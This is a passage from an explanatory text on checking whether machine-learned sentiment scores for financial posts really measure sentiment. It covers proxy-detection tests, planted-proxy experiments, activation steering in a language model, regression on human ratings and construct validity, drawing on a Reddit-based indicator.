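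Balancing is more useful when the labels record the right concept. Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. UNMASK found ten patterns there, six of which contained names of demographic groups. BERT had learned to treat these names as signs of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to build balanced data and retrained only BERT's final layer.

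The evaluation measured success by the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, each combining one of two labels with one of eight identities. It also compared UNMASK with simpler ways of finding the patterns.

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, with UNMASK's statistical checks | 68.2% | 90.5% |
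| A language model's suggestions, unchecked | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand, so the automatic patterns were a good substitute. The gain depends on the correction method. With a different one, UNMASK's patterns gave 66.0% and the single words gave 69.3%. On MNLI, retraining BERT's final layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make the model more robust. Another correction method did help, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut.

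### A planted proxy

Before relying on a test, researchers can check whether it detects a proxy they have planted. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* plants one using restaurant reviews. It trains the model on half of the 4,038 reviews that fit a rule (positive with "ambiance", or negative without it) and uses the 4,279 reviews that break the rule as the test set.

Sentiment and the mention of ambiance predict the label equally well in the training reviews but always disagree in the 4,279 counter-examples, so the researchers measured how often the model followed the ambiance rule on the counter-examples. They sensibly left out any run in which the first round of training had failed to produce the intended behaviour, because even a perfect association does not guarantee that a model will rely on it.

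Further training did not reliably remove the planted proxy. Consistency training, the study's main subject, rewards a model for giving consistent answers, often by training it on its own answers. It reduced reliance on "ambiance" in about half of 173 runs. None of the five methods that used the model's own answers changed that reliance by as much as four percentage points on average.

An ordinary sentiment model might also score some of the counter-examples too high, such as a negative review that praises the ambiance but complains about the food. Comparing the results with those of a model trained on unfiltered reviews would show how much of the error comes from the planted rule.

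The same design could test how well people find proxies in market data. A researcher could filter price-labelled posts so that those mentioning a weekday always preceded a rise and the others always preceded a fall, then train a model on them. Colleagues who did not know the rule would read the model's top-scoring posts. If they missed the weekdays, their failure to find a proxy in an ordinary market-trained model would be weak evidence that it has none.

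### Altering concepts inside a model

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change the model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues, who matched internal features to 46 economic topics, did this with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google. They gave it 2.1 million Reuters news alerts about US companies and asked whether each implied a positive or a negative return. They then turned a feature associated with positive sentiment up or down:

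new state = r + αd

Here r is the model's internal state, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets the strength of the change.

| α | Alerts classed as positive | Same-day return, "positive" alerts | Same-day return, "negative" alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| +100 | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |

Reading the texts that activate this feature could show only that they sound positive, while the intervention adds evidence that the feature affects the model's answers. But even the largest reduction left 58.4% of alerts classed as positive, so most of those answers apparently did not depend on this one feature. Other features may also represent positive sentiment.

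Changing the wording had much less predictable effects. When Chen and colleagues told the model to be "less optimistic", it classed at most 0.2% of alerts as positive. When they told it to be more risk-averse in another experiment, unrelated topics also became more or less active inside the model, by up to about half as much as risk aversion did. With strong enough instructions, the model preferred a project worth $7 million to an equally risky one worth $12 million. Turning up an internal risk-aversion feature never had this effect. Contrast pairs can mislead in the same way, because an edit that seems to change one property may change several inside the model.

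Asking the model what it relied on cannot replace these tests. Chen and colleagues asked a model to rate how important each topic was to a series of economic forecasts, then compared its ratings with the topics' measured contributions. The two agreed fairly well for some forecasts, but for four others, including the one for the interest rate on three-month US government debt, the correlation was not statistically significant.

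Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on price labels, using the internal features they had matched to 46 topics, none of which is sentiment. Trading on its predictions gave a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for a classifier that used the language model's ordinary, unlabelled representation. Of the ten features with the largest weights, four concerned the wider economy, four concerned financial markets and two concerned corporate finance. Some may still carry tone, since texts about rising revenue are mostly good news. But this list gives a designer little reason to call the output a sentiment score.

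### Regressing the score on independent ratings

Interventions show what can change a score. To see what explains its variation across real posts, researchers can ask people to rate each post for attitude and purchase intent without seeing the score, then fit

score = a + b × attitude + c × purchase

With perfect ratings, the constructed example gives a = 0.45, b = 0 and c = 0.15. Without the purchase ratings, b would be 0.0375.

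Errors in the ratings can have a similar effect. Suppose the raters overlook one purchase statement in five. Favourable posts contain more of the overlooked statements, so part of their effect is attributed to attitude, and b rises to about 0.012. With 1,000 posts, that is roughly four times its standard error, so a researcher could report a statistically significant effect of sentiment in a model that does not use it.

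Mistakes like this are likely, since even the annotators of the GameStop comments sometimes disagreed about purchase intent. Having several people rate each post reduces the problem. The regression should also include other suspected features, such as company events and the share's recent return, because an unrated feature can distort the result in the same way.

### Construct validity

All these tests assess construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is named for. A sentiment score should agree with other measures of sentiment, which psychologists call convergent validity. It should also differ from measures of other things, such as purchase intent and the recent price trend, which they call discriminant validity. And it should measure the same thing in new data.

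The constructed model fails on all three counts. The table shows how its score correlates with each property, first in the original posts and then on the bargain hunters' forum described earlier.

| Property | Original posts | Bargain hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Purchase statement | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In real data, sentiment and intent will often be related, so a good sentiment score may correlate somewhat with intent. It should correlate clearly more strongly with independent ratings of sentiment, and it should still follow sentiment when sentiment and intent disagree.

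Agreement with another sentiment tool is useful only if that tool has been checked separately. Two models trained on the same price movements could agree because they rely on the same proxy.

### An indicator labelled from text first

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by labelling sentiment from the text and looking at prices afterwards. Wagner and Metzler, in *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank that does not represent the bank's official view, did this with more than eight million Reddit posts. GPT-5.1 read each post's title and text and called it positive, negative or neutral. Wagner and Metzler then gave more weight to posts with many upvotes and comments, and compared each day's totals with those of the previous year:

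indicator = z(positive) − z(negative)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the day's weighted total differs from its average over the past 365 days.

No price enters the labels directly, so any link between the readings and the market is a finding rather than a product of the training. Higher readings on r/wallstreetbets were followed by a slightly higher S&P 500 the next day. The link was weaker but still significant after Wagner and Metzler removed the part of each reading that prices and earlier readings could predict. This makes it less likely that the link exists simply because the readings follow the price trend.

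The indicator's Reddit readings had a correlation of 0.39 with an established weekly survey of investors' expectations taken a week later. This is moderate evidence of agreement, though expecting prices to rise is not the same as having a favourable attitude. The indicator also moved broadly with an established index of trading by customers of the broker Charles Schwab, but the two diverged widely in 13 of 84 months. This cannot show that the indicator separates attitude from buying, because Schwab's customers are generally older and wealthier than Reddit users, and that could explain the divergence.

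The labels still need validation. Wagner and Metzler had GPT-5.1 label 73,669 posts ten more times, and its sentiment labels matched the original ones 88.9% of the time. It rarely switched between positive and negative. Its labels for trade direction, such as a bet on a rise or a fall, matched only 73.8% of the time. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

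Wagner and Metzler also read a small number of posts and found the model's explanations of its labels coherent. But such explanations can misrepresent what a model relied on, as we saw with the economic forecasts. Wagner and Metzler prefer GPT-5.1 to FinBERT, which labelled far more posts neutral and often missed irony and slang. But labelling fewer posts neutral does not by itself make a model more accurate.

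Price trends could also enter the labels through the text. Wagner and Metzler count posts about gains as positive and posts about losses as negative. One of their negative examples reports that the Dow fell by 1,200 points. That post describes a price movement, which its author might have welcomed. GPT-5.1's training data may also include how famous episodes such as GameStop turned out, which could affect how it interprets posts written before the outcome.

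Human ratings would help show whether the score measures sentiment or something else. If the labels are right about 90% of the time, researchers could estimate their accuracy to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 400 posts. Raters could judge attitude, purchase intent and descriptions of past prices separately. Researchers would need a second sample of posts in which these disagree, such as cheerful posts about a loss or gloomy posts by people who are buying, because a random sample may contain too few.
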